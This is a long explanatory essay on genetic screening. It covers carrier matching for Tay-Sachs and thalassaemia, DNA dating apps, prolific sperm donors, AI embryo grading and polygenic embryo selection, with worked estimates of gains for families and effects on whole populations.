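Tay-Sachs became more than 90% rarer among Jews in the United States and Canada, according to *Population-based genetic screening for reproductive counseling* (Kaback, 2000). Lerner and Berman date this fall to 1993 or earlier. Dor Yeshorim can't have caused most of it, because by 2006 it had prevented little more than 825 matches across all the diseases it screened for. Screening programmes that gave people their own results reached far more people, and Kaback estimates that prenatal testing prevented more than 600 affected births worldwide.

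Rising intermarriage probably helped too. Desnick cites figures showing that the rate among American Jews rose from 17% in the early 1960s to 52% in the late 1980s. If 52% of Ashkenazi carriers marry into a population where 1 in 250 people are carriers, and the rest marry into one where 1 in 30 are, the chance that a carrier's partner is also a carrier falls by nearly half, even without testing.

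Dor Yeshorim is probably responsible for most of the decline in Tay-Sachs within strictly Orthodox communities, where intermarriage and abortion are rare. Nautilus reports that a Brooklyn hospital's Tay-Sachs ward, which once had a waiting list, has closed.

### Why the variant hardly becomes rarer

In Desnick's figures for Ashkenazi Jews, 1 adult in 30 is a carrier. Each carrier has one faulty copy out of two, so the variant's frequency is 1 in 60, or about 0.017. If people pair without regard to the variant, both partners are carriers in 1 couple in 900, and 1 baby in 3,600 has the disease.

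Those 3,600 babies have 7,200 copies of the gene between them, of which 120 are faulty. The sick baby has two of these, and 118 healthy carriers have one each. When the sick baby dies, its two faulty copies are lost, and the variant's frequency falls from 1 in 60 to 118 in 7,198, or 1 in 61, a drop of about 0.0003. Selection against a fatal recessive disease is this weak because nearly all the faulty copies are in healthy people.

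If q is the variant's frequency in one generation, then:

frequency in the next generation = q ÷ (1 + q)

The frequency therefore goes from 1 in 60 to 1 in 61, then 1 in 62, and so on. It takes 60 generations, or at least 1,500 years, to halve.

If a matching service prevents all carriers from pairing with each other, none of the 3,600 babies has the disease. The 120 faulty copies are in 120 healthy carriers, who can all grow up to have children, so the variant's frequency stays at 1 in 60. After ten generations, 1 adult in 30 would still be a carrier, compared with 1 in 35 without the service. In terms of the Robertson–Price identity, the service has removed the link between the variant and the number of surviving children. The service has to continue, because the disease would return as soon as carriers began to pair with each other again.

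Prenatal testing has a slightly different effect if carrier couples end affected pregnancies and have another child each time. The variant still becomes rarer, but about a third more slowly than if they did not have another child. Two-thirds of these couples' healthy children are carriers, so the additional births return some copies of the variant to the population.

The calculation for matching assumes that carriers have as many children as other people. *Performance of Swedish Warmblood fragile foal syndrome carriers and breeding prospects* shows that this may not hold in animal breeding. The study simulated a horse population in which 10% of animals initially carried a fatal recessive variant. After 20 generations, an average of 4.4% were carriers if breeders avoided mating carriers with each other and 4.5% if they did not. If carriers had left as many offspring as other horses, avoidance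 should have kept the average near 10%, so they presumably left fewer for some other reason. Something similar could happen among people if families refused to let their children marry known carriers. Dor Yeshorim keeps carriers' results secret, which protects their marriage prospects and, as a side effect, preserves the variant.

Australian data fit the calculation but can't test it. Lew and colleagues studied Sydney and Melbourne, where Jewish schools offer screening and students learn their own results. Between 1995 and 2011, two Jewish babies were born with Tay-Sachs, compared with an expected 4.1. None of their parents had been screened through the program. With 4.1 cases expected, there is more than a one-in-five probability of seeing two or fewer by chance alone. Among 7,756 students tested, 1 in 31 was a carrier, about the same rate as in Jewish populations elsewhere since 1970. This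 rate is too imprecise to reveal selection, since its 95% range runs from about 1 in 27 to 1 in 35, and the study covered less than one generation.

### Thalassaemia screening in Cyprus

Beta thalassaemia is a recessive disease in which the body makes too little haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Most patients in Cyprus need regular transfusions. Kountouris, Kousiappa and colleagues (2016), in *The molecular spectrum and distribution of haemoglobinopathies in Cyprus*, put the carrier rate there at around 12%. If people paired at random, about 1 couple in 70 would be at risk of having a child with the disease, and about 1 baby in 280 would have it.

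Cyprus started screening for thalassaemia in 1972. Angastiniotis, Christou and colleagues (2022), in *The Outcomes of Patients with Haemoglobin Disorders in Cyprus*, report that by 1976 Cyprus was sending carrier couples to Britain for prenatal diagnosis, which became available on the island in 1980. In 1983 the Church of Cyprus began requiring a certificate of carrier testing before marriage. This requirement misses couples who have children without a church wedding, and Cyprus Mail's *Thalassaemia prevention methods need modernising* (2023) reports a call for the authorities to provide them with certificates.

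Kountouris and colleagues report that affected births fell from an expected 30 to 50 a year to fewer than five. Unlike Dor Yeshorim, the Cypriot programme did not depend on keeping carriers apart. The study's sample includes 2,335 unrelated carriers from couples who had prenatal tests between 1995 and 2015, so more than 1,100 carrier couples had conceived together.

Because the variants are more common than the Tay-Sachs variant, selection against them could be stronger. If every patient died without having children, the carrier rate would fall from 12% to about 11.3% in one generation. But treatment has weakened this selection. Angastiniotis and colleagues estimate that 89% of one group of transfusion-dependent patients survive to age 40.

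Other places require testing by law. *Statutory Premarital Haemoglobinopathy Screening, Marriage Decisions, and Affected Births* (Qumairy, Almowalad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed programmes in seven countries or territories, most of which left the decision to marry to the couple. On average, about a third of at-risk couples did not marry. Excluding a study of only two couples, the share ranged from 2% in one part of Iraqi Kurdistan to 55% in one Iranian province.

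Gaza is the most informative case because its programme offered no prenatal diagnosis. After testing became compulsory in 2000, 66 of 122 at-risk couples did not marry, and registered affected births fell from 15–20 a year to 4 in 2005. Separations can't explain the whole fall, because they would have prevented only about half of the births to newly tested couples, and carriers who had married before 2000 could still have affected children. Qumairy and colleagues rate the evidence on all these programmes as very uncertain.

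### DNA on dating apps

In 2019 the Harvard geneticist George Church described a dating app that would apply the same principle to the general public. It would compare users' DNA and never show carriers of the same severe recessive disease to each other. For a disease with a carrier rate of 1 in 250, it would hide about 1 profile in 250 from each carrier and none from anyone else, so users would lose very little choice. Screening for any one disease would also bring little benefit, since both people would be carriers in only 1 pair in 62,500, so the app would need to cover many diseases at once.

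Dor Yeshorim checks couples before they become attached because its community rejects most of the alternatives. Other couples can meet first, take a carrier test before having children, and use prenatal or embryo testing if both are carriers. Karen Litwack of the Center for Jewish Genetics in Chicago told Nautilus that the Orthodox model probably wouldn't work in the wider community, where people choose their own partners and want to know their own results.

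Other services have promised attraction rather than healthy children. In Fortune's *When DNA is the matchmaker* (2014), the head of the dating site SingldOut claimed that "you could actually determine chemistry between two people based on their genes". These services have usually relied on the HLA genes, which help the immune system recognise germs and vary greatly between people. In theory, parents with different HLA variants could have children who resist a wider range of infections, so evolution might have made people prefer partners whose variants differ from their own.

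The best-known evidence is an experiment that Claus Wedekind and colleagues published in 1995. Women smelled T-shirts that men had worn for two nights and tended to prefer the shirts of men whose HLA variants differed from their own. Women taking the contraceptive pill showed the opposite preference. In 1997 Carole Ober and colleagues found that couples among the Hutterites, a small religious community in North America, shared fewer HLA variants than expected.

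Later studies mostly failed to confirm the idea. In 2008 Raphaëlle Chaix and colleagues reported that partners in about 30 American couples of European ancestry were unusually different from each other in this part of the genome, but Adnan Derti and colleagues found no such pattern in 2010 when they added more couples. In 2020 Ilona Croy and colleagues compared 3,691 German married couples with random pairs and found no difference in HLA similarity. In a meta-analysis that year, Jan Havlíček and colleagues found no overall preference for the smell of people with different HLA variants.

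An app could still pair people with different HLA types, regardless of their own preferences. More of their children would then inherit two different versions of these genes, but the pairing alone would not make any version more or less common.

### Donors with very many children

Sperm and egg banks let customers search for a genetic parent by characteristics such as height, hair colour and education, much as they would on a dating site. Unlike a match on a dating site, a popular sperm donor can have hundreds of children. Egg donors can't, because each collection yields a limited number of eggs.

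In December 2025 a group of European public broadcasters reported that one donor to the European Sperm Bank, a Danish company, had fathered at least 197 children in several countries. Some of his sperm carried a harmful variant of TP53, a gene that protects against cancer. A single copy of such a variant greatly increases the risk. The donor was healthy because most of his cells lacked the variant, and routine screening missed it. Some of the children who inherited it developed cancer, and some died.

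Britain limits each donor to ten families and Denmark to twelve, but these limits apply only within each country. When the broadcasters published their report, no binding international limit existed. The European Sperm Bank had set its own worldwide maximum of 75 families per donor.

Even 200 children of one donor hardly affect a population average. If the donor's polygenic score for some trait is 2 standard deviations (SD) above average, the children's scores will be 1 SD higher on average than with a typical donor. Among a million births, those 200 children would raise the average score by 0.0002 SD.

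A single donor can, however, make a rare variant much more common. Suppose 50 of the other children in that million have a particular harmful variant, and the donor carries one copy in all his cells. About 100 of his 200 children will inherit it, tripling the total to 150. If the variant is recessive, these children will be healthy carriers, but two half-siblings who meet without knowing they are related have a 1 in 4 chance of both having inherited it from him. With a worldwide limit of ten families and two children in each, the donor would add about 10 carriers instead of 100.

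## Choosing among embryos: how much one family can change

Software in an IVF clinic affects a family later than a matching service does. The parents have already found each other, and the choice is among their own embryos.

An IVF cycle begins with hormone injections to mature several eggs at once. A doctor collects the eggs, an embryologist fertilises them, and the embryos grow in an incubator for five or six days. Those that develop well become blastocysts, hollow balls of cells that can implant in the womb. The clinic usually transfers one and freezes the others for later attempts. Numbers fall at every step. *Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF* (Illingworth, Venetis and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,066 women at 14 clinics in Australia and Europe. On average they had about 15 eggs, of which 9 fertilised normally and 5 became blastocysts by the fifth day.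 About 42% of the women had a baby from their first transfer. The study included only women under 42 with at least two early blastocysts, and many other patients have fewer embryos.

When there are several blastocysts, someone has to decide which to transfer first. Image-based grading ranks them by their chance of producing a pregnancy, and polygenic screening ranks them by polygenic score. To get these scores, an embryologist removes a few cells from each embryo's outer layer, and a laboratory reads their DNA.

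### Ranking embryos by their pictures

Embryologists traditionally examine blastocysts under a microscope and grade them by how far they have developed and how regular their cells look. *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026* (Dirican, 2026) cites a study in which ten experienced embryologists each picked one embryo from each of 100 sets. All ten agreed on only half of the sets. Software should at least be more consistent. Vitrolife sells iDAScore, a deep-learning program trained on time-lapse videos to recognize patterns of growth that tend to lead to pregnancy.

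Illingworth and colleagues, some of whom work for Vitrolife, ran the first randomised trial of deep learning for choosing embryos. iDAScore chose the embryo for half of the women, and embryologists using a shared grading scheme chose for the other half. The trial was meant to show that the pregnancy rate with iDAScore was at most 5 percentage points lower. The rate was 46.5% with iDAScore and 48.2% with the embryologists. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 7.7 points lower to 4.3 points higher with iDAScore, so the trial couldn't rule out a drop of more than 5 points. The live birth rate was also slightly lower with iDAScore, at 39.8% compared with 43.5%, but chance could explain the gap. The software took about 21 seconds to assess a patient's embryos, and the embryologists took 208.

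For 66% of the women in the software group, standard grading would have picked the same embryo, so the trial compared different choices in only about a third of cases. The software did worst among women who had frozen all their embryos before the first transfer. Their pregnancy rate was 49.5% with iDAScore and 61.3% with embryologists, though this subgroup difference may be due to chance. Universitair Ziekenhuis Brussel's *Automated AI ranking of embryos with iDAScore* describes a new trial in this group, with 1,325 patients planned.

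Another program did better in LOTUS, a trial with 442 patients at seven American clinics, described in Chang (2026), *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization*. The trial met its goal of showing that the pregnancy rate with the software was not materially worse, but it was too small to test whether the software was better. Chang concludes that clinics should judge each program separately. European Medical Journal's *AI in Embryology* reports that four general-purpose chatbots, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, all had limited ability to predict live births from the images in 151 transfers.

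Dirican points out that if a patient keeps having transfers until her frozen embryos run out, any ranking changes the order of the transfers but not the total number of babies. Ranking can still change which babies she has, because many families stop after one or two. A grading program could therefore influence which genotypes are born without changing the birth rate.

### Does grading favour boys, or particular genes?

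A grading method can unintentionally favour some embryos. *Embryo selection tools in IVF can favour XY embryos*, a study by researchers at University College London, compared three methods on 1,334 embryos whose sex was known from genetic tests. Manual grading and an older program, KIDScore D3, gave higher scores to male embryos, but a deep-learning program, CHLOE EQ, did not.

In The Persistent's *Could IVF be skewing the population male?*, Helen O'Neill, one of the researchers, suggests why IVF might produce more boys. Female embryos have two X chromosomes and must shut one down in each cell, which may slow their early growth. If so, choosing embryos that grow fast would favour males. *Does the sex ratio of singleton births after frozen single blastocyst transfer* fits this explanation. It found that 55.1% of the babies were boys, compared with about 51% in births generally, and the share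 was higher when the embryo's outer layer had a better grade. In the iDAScore trial, boys made up 53.5% of births in the software group and 58.6% in the embryologists' group, a difference that could easily be chance.

Scimex's *Can AI predict an embryo's sex before we can?* reports that a program trained on more than 500 videos predicted an embryo's sex with about 61% accuracy from around the third day. A program trained only to predict pregnancy could pick up the same signs of sex.

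A surplus of boys would hardly affect polygenic scores, since sons and daughters inherit all chromosomes except the sex chromosomes in the same way. A correlation between image grades and polygenic scores would matter more. If it were 0.05 among one couple's embryos, choosing the one with the highest image grade out of five would raise the child's score by about 0.04 SD on average. Choosing the one with the highest score would raise it by 0.82 SD, 20 times as much.

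Neither the iDAScore trial nor the London study measured such a correlation. Clinics that have videos and DNA from the same embryos could measure it. They would also need to compare the software with embryologists, whose grading may already favour some genotypes.

### The gain from choosing on a score

For a trait that varies by degree, the average benefit of polygenic screening depends on three numbers:

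expected gain = expected best of n × SD of the score among siblings × within-family effect of the score

The expected best of n is how far, on average, the highest of n random draws from a bell-shaped distribution lies above the mean, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. It rises more slowly as n grows because each new embryo is less likely than the last to beat all the others.

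The second number, the SD of scores among siblings, is about 0.71 times the SD in the population, because half of the variance in a score lies within families and the square root of a half is about 0.71. The third number is how much siblings differ in the trait for each SD of difference in their scores. Researchers estimate this within-family effect by comparing adult siblings.

Herasight, an American company that sells polygenic embryo screening, has developed a score for cognitive ability. Its researchers tested the score on 4,642 pairs of siblings of European ancestry in UK Biobank whose data they hadn't used to build it. Across families, people with a score 1 SD higher did 0.406 SD better on a short reasoning test. Between siblings, the effect was 0.355 SD, about 88% as large. Among 736 pairs of American siblings aged 9 and 10, the within-family effect was almost the same, at 0.363 SD.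 The company keeps the details of how it builds the score secret because they are part of its product, so outsiders can't fully check these figures.

With five embryos, the calculation is:

1.163 × 0.707 × 0.355 = 0.29 SD

IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, so the gain from choosing the best of five embryos is about 4.4 IQ points. The 95% range is about 3.9 to 4.9 points, allowing only for sampling error in the within-family effect. With ten embryos, the gain is about 5.8 points.

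These gains are relative to picking one of the couple's embryos at random. Comparing the best of five with the worst would double the figure to 8.8 points, but nobody would otherwise choose the worst. The calculation also assumes that:

- the couple ranks embryos by this score alone;
- the laboratory reads each embryo's DNA accurately;
- the score works as well for the couple's children as it did for the siblings in UK Biobank;
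- every embryo would become a baby if the clinic transferred it;
- the parents' own scores are unrelated.

The last assumption matters little here. In the Norwegian cohort, partners' scores for intelligence correlated at 0.04, which would reduce the gain by about 2%.

### Lost embryos and noisy tests

The assumption that every embryo would become a baby matters much more. Capalbo, de Wert and colleagues (2024), in *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, point out that the number of embryos in such calculations really means the number that would end in a live birth. Suppose each embryo has a 40% chance of becoming a baby, whatever its score, which is close to the rate in the iDAScore trial. The clinic transfers the embryos in order of score, highest first, until one becomes a baby. With five embryos, the average gain falls from 4.4 points to 2.0, and about 8% of couples have no baby.

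Correcting for test error, by contrast, raises the estimate. The UK Biobank test has only 13 questions, and people who took it twice often got different results, with a correlation of 0.607 between the two sittings. This noise hides part of the link between the score and ability. The standard correction divides the effect by the square root of that correlation, which raises it from 0.355 to 0.456. This estimates what a long, accurate test would show, assuming that people's results changed between sittings only because of noise. Herasight's researchers got a similar figure, 0.44, by combining several tests.

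The table shows average gains in IQ points under each set of assumptions.

| Embryos | Basic formula | 40% chance of birth per embryo | Corrected for test error | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 7.0 | 5.3 | 9.0 | 6.8 |

*What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026), a sceptical overview by a genetics researcher in Oslo, says that ranking doesn't work with fewer than five embryos because siblings are too similar. The formula doesn't support such a sharp limit, since two viable embryos give nearly half the gain of five. But Porneso is right that the method suits infertile couples badly, because they often have few embryos, and with only one the gain is zero. Young, fertile couples have the most to gain, but they would have to go through IVF solely to choose an embryo.

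Parents can also infer little about one child from an average gain. If siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5, a child chosen from five viable embryos would have a higher IQ than an unselected sibling about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### What has changed since 2019

In 2019 Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues made a lower estimate of the likely gain, about 2.5 IQ points, and concluded that screening for such traits was of limited use. The statistical geneticist Sasha Gusev writes in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* that they also checked their theory against real large families. Their reasoning still holds, but polygenic scores have improved since then.

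Gusev calculated a gain of about 3.5 IQ points from choosing among ten embryos, using a score that explained 4.9% of the differences in IQ, which he took to be the accuracy then available. Herasight reports a within-family effect of 0.355, which squared gives 12.6% of the differences explained, or 2.6 times as much. The gain grows with the square root of the share explained, so Herasight's score would make it 1.6 times as large.

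Gusev also estimated the best result any score of this type could achieve. From a large study of siblings, he took 14% as the limit for IQ, which gives a gain of about 6 points when choosing among ten embryos. Herasight's score comes surprisingly close to that limit. Its accuracy could be overstated, or the limit could be too low, because noisy tests hide genetic effects in sibling studies too. For years of education, Gusev's limit is only 4%. Choosing among ten embryos would then add about ten months of schooling, and adding another ten months would take around 1,000 embryos.

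He doubts that a few IQ points would improve a child's life much, since IQ may go with good health and high income partly because a comfortable background contributes to all three. Herasight's sibling data partly address this doubt, because siblings share that background. The sibling with a score 1 SD higher had, on average, 0.15 SD more education and 0.10 SD more family income, and reported slightly better health. Choosing the best of five viable embryos would add about 0.13 SD of education and 0.09 SD of income. The researchers found no clear link with happiness or satisfaction at work.

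### Why a small shift can halve a disease risk

Companies mainly advertise polygenic screening as a way to avoid disease. People usually either have a disease or don't, so a gain in SDs means little until it is converted into a risk. The liability threshold model does this by assuming that everyone has a liability to the disease, an unobserved total of all the genetic and other influences on it. Liability follows a bell curve, and people above a certain threshold become ill. For a disease that affects 1% of people, the threshold is 2.33 SD above the average.

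Capalbo and colleagues report that the score for schizophrenia, which affects about 1% of people, explains around 7% of the differences in liability. The square root of 0.07 is 0.265, so choosing the lowest-scoring of five embryos lowers the expected liability by:

1.163 × 0.707 × 0.265 = 0.22 SD

That small shift cuts the risk from 1% to about 0.5%. The bell curve falls steeply at the threshold, so most people who become ill are only just above it.

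Excluding high-risk embryos achieves far less. If the clinic discards embryos with risk scores in the top 2% of the population and picks at random from the rest, the risk falls by only about 6% on the same assumptions, because about 92% of future patients come from the other 98% of embryos. This difference was the main result of a 2021 study by Todd Lencz, Shai Carmi and colleagues. They calculated the effects of both strategies for schizophrenia and Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut, and then used real people's genomes to simulate the children of virtual couples.

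In *What's the use?*, a commentary on that study, Fletcher, Wu and Lu (2021) argue that well-informed parents are unlikely to want the strategy that works. Parents may be willing to reject a high-risk embryo but uneasy about selecting the best one. They would also struggle to decide what "best" means, since the embryo with the lowest risk of schizophrenia might have the highest risk of Crohn's disease.

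Companies address the second problem by combining many risks into one index. Capalbo and colleagues describe a study in which the company Genomic Prediction tested such an index on nearly 12,000 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank. The index combined scores for 11 diseases, weighted by their expected effect on years of healthy life. Picking the sibling with the better index instead of a random one reduced the risk of the typical disease by 20%. A later version with 20 diseases typically reduced risk by about 8%. Parents who care mostly about one severe disease would do better to use that disease's score alone.

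### Relative and absolute risk

For parents, the absolute reduction in risk, in percentage points, is more informative than the relative reduction, because a 50% lower risk sounds large whether the disease is common or rare. The table applies the threshold model to three diseases, using the frequencies and score accuracies that Capalbo and colleagues give. It assumes five viable embryos and scores that work as well between siblings as between unrelated people.

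| Disease | Usual risk | Risk with lowest score of five | Relative reduction | Couples screened per case avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crohn's disease | 0.5% | 0.26% | 49% | about 410 |
| Schizophrenia | 1% | 0.51% | 49% | about 200 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 10% | 6.1% | 39% | about 26 |

The relative reduction is smallest for diabetes, but screening for it would prevent far more cases. Absolute reductions are also larger when the disease runs in the family. Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* estimates that if both parents have type 2 diabetes, choosing among ten embryos could lower a child's lifetime risk from about 50% to 30–40%, depending on ancestry.

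Published estimates differ mainly because they use different scores. Patrick Turley and colleagues (2021), whose results Capalbo and colleagues summarise, calculated relative risk reductions of 15% to 35% for couples of European ancestry choosing among ten embryos. They considered nine diseases, including diabetes, heart disease and several cancers. A newer study, *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores*, reports reductions of 27% to 67% with only five embryos, for a partly different set of diseases. Its best score explains 22.9% of the differences in liability to type 2 diabetes, compared with the 9% used for the table above. With that score, the diabetes risk in the table would fall to 4.2% instead of 6.1%.

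### Does crossing the threshold matter?

Gusev objects that the threshold model can make a trivial change look like a cure. His example is severe obesity, defined as a body mass index (BMI) above 40. Choosing the best of ten embryos would lower a child's BMI by only a point or two, but it would reduce the risk of severe obesity by nearly 45%. Someone whose BMI is 40 instead of 41 no longer counts as severely obese but has almost all the same health problems.

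Psychiatric conditions may work in a similar way. Gusev simulated people with the most severe form of a schizophrenia-like condition and replaced each with a sibling chosen by score. Many of the replacements no longer met the strict definition, but most of those still had a liability in the top 5% of the population. Screening would then often make symptoms milder instead of preventing them.

The objection is weaker for diseases with a real dividing line. Gusev accepts that a person either has cancer or doesn't, so moving someone below the threshold prevents a case. Making symptoms milder also has some value. Sibling studies count real diagnoses, but they don't settle the matter because doctors often diagnose by a cutoff.

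### Companies against each other

Gusev warns that scores from ordinary GWAS contain an unknown mixture of direct effects and family influences. The best way to address this concern is to test the scores on siblings. Herasight reports that 16 of its 17 disease scores predicted about as well within families as between them, with osteoporosis the exception. The study of nine scores found the same for eight of them, using 40,872 siblings from 18,840 families. These tests show how well a score distinguishes between siblings, even when the mixture behind it is unknown.

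Genomic Prediction's online calculator advertised a 38% lower risk of type 2 diabetes with five embryos. Herasight, a competitor, says the calculator compared unrelated people instead of siblings. Scores vary about 1.4 times as much among unrelated people as among siblings, and Herasight puts the correct reduction at about 27%. Genomic Prediction's website does say that reductions in IVF would be somewhat smaller than the calculator shows.

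Herasight also criticises Orchid, another company, for including age when it reported how well its score predicts Alzheimer's disease. Age predicts Alzheimer's very well, but it can't help anyone choose between embryos. Orchid replied that it had used the same method as the study it was comparing its score with, and in July 2025 it added a figure that excludes age. A third company, Nucleus, reportedly used only 12 variants in its score for ADHD, a trait influenced by very many variants.

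Herasight profits if customers distrust its rivals, so its comparisons need independent checks. For example, Herasight says a study of Genomic Prediction's index showed no clear benefit for 11 of 20 diseases, but Capalbo and colleagues say the same study showed clear benefits for most of the 20. Their review also has commercial ties, since its first author works for Juno Genetics, a company that tests embryos.

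### Couples of other ancestries

Turley and colleagues predicted much smaller reductions for couples of non-European ancestry, especially African ancestry. A score usually includes variants that are merely near the ones that affect the trait. Which variants tend to be inherited together differs by ancestry, so a score that works in one group can lose much of its accuracy in another. Capalbo and colleagues report that the loss may exceed 75% in African populations.

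Companies reply that they can reduce the problem by giving more weight to variants with a known biological function, which are more likely to have an effect in people of any ancestry. Herasight says this made its disease scores more accurate in every ancestry group it tested, though large gaps remain. Its cognitive score kept about 66% of its effect among African American children and 59% among East Asian American children, although the East Asian American figure comes from only 136 children and is very uncertain. If the effect between siblings shrinks by the same proportion, the gain from choosing the highest-scoring of five embryos falls from 4.4 IQ points to about 2.9 for African American couples. These percentages describe how well the score works in each group and can't be used to compare the groups' abilities.

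When parents have mixed ancestry, their embryos inherit different proportions of, say, African and European DNA. Many scores vary with ancestry for reasons unrelated to the trait, so ranking the embryos by score may partly rank them by ancestry. Better training data won't necessarily solve this problem. Researchers can adjust scores for ancestry, but Capalbo and colleagues say it is unclear whether any adjustment removes the whole effect.

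### Side effects on other traits

Many genetic variants affect several traits, which geneticists call pleiotropy, so choosing an embryo for one trait can change its chances of another. Turley and colleagues warned that selecting for education could raise the risk of bipolar disorder, because the two share some variants. Gusev estimates that choosing the embryo with the highest education score out of ten would multiply that risk by about 1.4, which for a condition that affects 1% of people would mean a risk of 1.4%.

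Herasight's researchers looked for such side effects by comparing their cognitive score, which deliberately excluded education data, with 20 psychological traits in American children. Children with higher scores had fewer symptoms of ADHD and fewer unusual experiences of the kind that can precede psychosis. They had no more autistic traits than other children. But the children were only 9 or 10, too young for most cases of bipolar disorder or schizophrenia to have appeared. The study also compared children from different families, so advantages at home could have hidden a harmful genetic effect.

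Gusev's estimate may overstate the side effects because it uses genetic correlations from the general population, and he notes that correlations within families may be lower. Parents could also look at an embryo's bipolar score before choosing, but nobody can check for side effects on traits that researchers haven't measured.

### Waiting for the children to grow up

No one has yet compared screened and unscreened children as adults. Capalbo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that couples in the low hundreds had used Genomic Prediction's service and that only a few babies had been reported. Many of the diseases that companies screen for appear at around age 50 or later, and a child born in 2026 won't turn 50 until 2076.

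Supporters of screening can point out that siblings provide a natural test, because they, like embryos, received random halves of the same parents' DNA, and researchers can see which of them became ill. They can also note that clinics screen embryos for harmful variants in *BRCA* genes, which greatly raise the risk of breast cancer, without waiting for a lifelong trial. Capalbo and colleagues reply that scientists understand how those variants cause disease, which is seldom true of the variants in a polygenic score.

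Studies of today's adult siblings also can't show how well a score will work for children who grow up in different conditions. Variants linked to smoking help predict how long older people live now, but they will matter less if few of today's children smoke. Heart attacks may become easier to prevent, which would make a lower genetic risk of having one less valuable. Capalbo and colleagues expect scores to lose accuracy over the coming decades but say they can't easily predict how much. They argue that clinics should offer polygenic screening only as part of research until its benefits and harms are clearer.

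## From one family to a whole population

Choosing among embryos can raise one child's score a lot, but the effect on a country's average depends on how many parents do it:

change in the population average = share of all births selected × average gain per selected birth

Choosing the highest-scoring of five embryos raises the child's polygenic score by 0.82 SD on average, according to the gain formula. If parents chose 1 baby in 100 this way, the average score of all babies would rise by 0.008 SD.

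Choosing a partner does not change a population's genetic average unless it also affects family size, so dating is not comparable to embryo screening in that respect. Delian Asparouhov of Founders Fund, which invests in fertility companies, makes the comparison, arguing that everyone who picks a partner is already practising a form of genetic selection. "If this is eugenics, then so is Hinge," he says in Al Majalla's *How much would you pay for a smarter baby?*, reprinted from The Economist.

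The education score in Iceland fell by about 0.03 SD per generation. To offset that, parents would have to select embryos for about 3.6% of all births (0.03 ÷ 0.82). All of these parents would need five embryos that could each become a baby, and would have to rank them by that same education score. Each later generation would have to do the same, because the fall would happen again.

### How many births are open to selection

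Only IVF patients have embryos to choose from, so the share of babies born through IVF limits how much of the population embryo screening can affect. *For the First Time, More Than 100,000 Babies Born Through IVF* (2026), a press release from the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, reports 100,158 such births in the United States in 2024. HealthDay's *Fertility rate decreased 1 percent from 2023 to 2024* (2025) gives 3,628,934 births in all, so the IVF share was 2.8%. In 2000 it was about 0.9%, based on the counts in *IVF and global birth rates*.

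Britain is slightly ahead. *Fertility treatment 2024* (2026), a statistical report by the British fertility regulator, HFEA, puts IVF at 3.2% of births in 2024, up from under 1.4% in 2004. Japan is far ahead of both. About 77,000 IVF babies were born there in 2022, a tenth of all births. Some American states had also passed 3.6% by 2022. USAFacts' *How many IVF babies are born in the US?* gives 6.2% for Massachusetts and 7.3% for Washington, DC.

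The table shows how far the average education score of American babies would rise in one generation at different levels of uptake. The last column assumes that each of the five embryos has a 40% chance of becoming a baby, which cuts the average gain from 0.82 to 0.37 SD. The figures in brackets compare the rise with the Icelandic fall.

| Babies selected on the education score | Share of all births | Rise with five viable embryos | Rise with a 40% chance of birth per embryo |
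|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a year | 0.03% | 0.0002 SD (under 1%) | 0.0001 SD (under 1%) |
| One IVF baby in ten | 0.28% | 0.002 SD (8%) | 0.001 SD (3%) |
| Half of IVF babies | 1.4% | 0.011 SD (38%) | 0.005 SD (17%) |
| All IVF babies | 2.8% | 0.023 SD (76%) | 0.010 SD (34%) |
| One baby in ten | 10% | 0.082 SD (270%) | 0.037 SD (120%) |

The last column is more realistic, but may still be too optimistic. HFEA reports that 30% of the embryos British clinics transferred in 2024 led to a birth, but only 8% did for patients aged 43 or 44. If each embryo has a 40% chance of leading to a birth, about 8% of all births would have to come from selected embryos to offset the Icelandic fall. At a 30% chance, the share would be about 11%.

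IVF may also shift the average without any screening, because it lets some people have children when they otherwise couldn't. People with high education scores tend to start their families later, when conceiving is harder. If IVF parents' education scores are 0.2 SD above average, and none of their babies would exist without IVF, then IVF raises the American average by about 0.006 SD per generation. That is more than twice the effect of selecting one IVF baby in ten. The 0.2 SD is an assumption, but a study of IVF families' DNA could measure the actual difference.

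### Who pays for screening now

The 1,000 births in the table are a guess, because there is no reliable count of babies selected by polygenic score. In 2024, Capalbo and colleagues put the number of couples who had used one leading company's service in the low hundreds. Al Majalla describes a niche business that serves mostly very rich Americans.

Price is one reason for the low numbers. D'Agostino (2026) reports in *Optimized Offspring* that Orchid charges $2,500 per embryo, on top of an IVF cycle that starts at around $15,000. Nucleus sells a package of IVF and screening for about $40,000. Herasight charges up to $50,000 for screening alone. Only 15 American states require health insurers to cover IVF as part of maternity benefits. Even so, WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, reports that some people go through IVF only to screen their embryos.

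A government or a large insurer could afford these prices. Selecting 3.6% of American births means about 132,000 babies a year. Screening five embryos per baby at Orchid's price would cost about $1.7 billion a year, not counting the IVF.

Older embryo tests, which look for missing or extra chromosomes or for single-gene diseases, show how fast clinics can adopt a new one. According to *Impact of PGT Introduction on IVF Laboratory Workload*, the share of American IVF cycles that included such a test rose from 21% in 2015 to 44.9% in 2018. At the clinic in that study, it rose from 0.2% in 2015 to 72.9% in 2024. Adoption was not as quick everywhere, and in European figures up to 2018 the share was only 7.1%. Polygenic scores need the same few cells from the embryo as the older tests. Where clinics already take these cells, adding the scores mostly requires more DNA analysis and more money.

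Surveys suggest that many more people would use screening if it were cheap. Al Majalla reports that nearly three-quarters of Americans say they would use polygenic screening, particularly for common diseases, if they were already having IVF. In a survey published in *Science* in 2023, 43% said they would use it to improve a child's chance of getting into an elite university, provided it was safe and free. These answers are hypothetical, and most of the people who give them will never have embryos to choose from.

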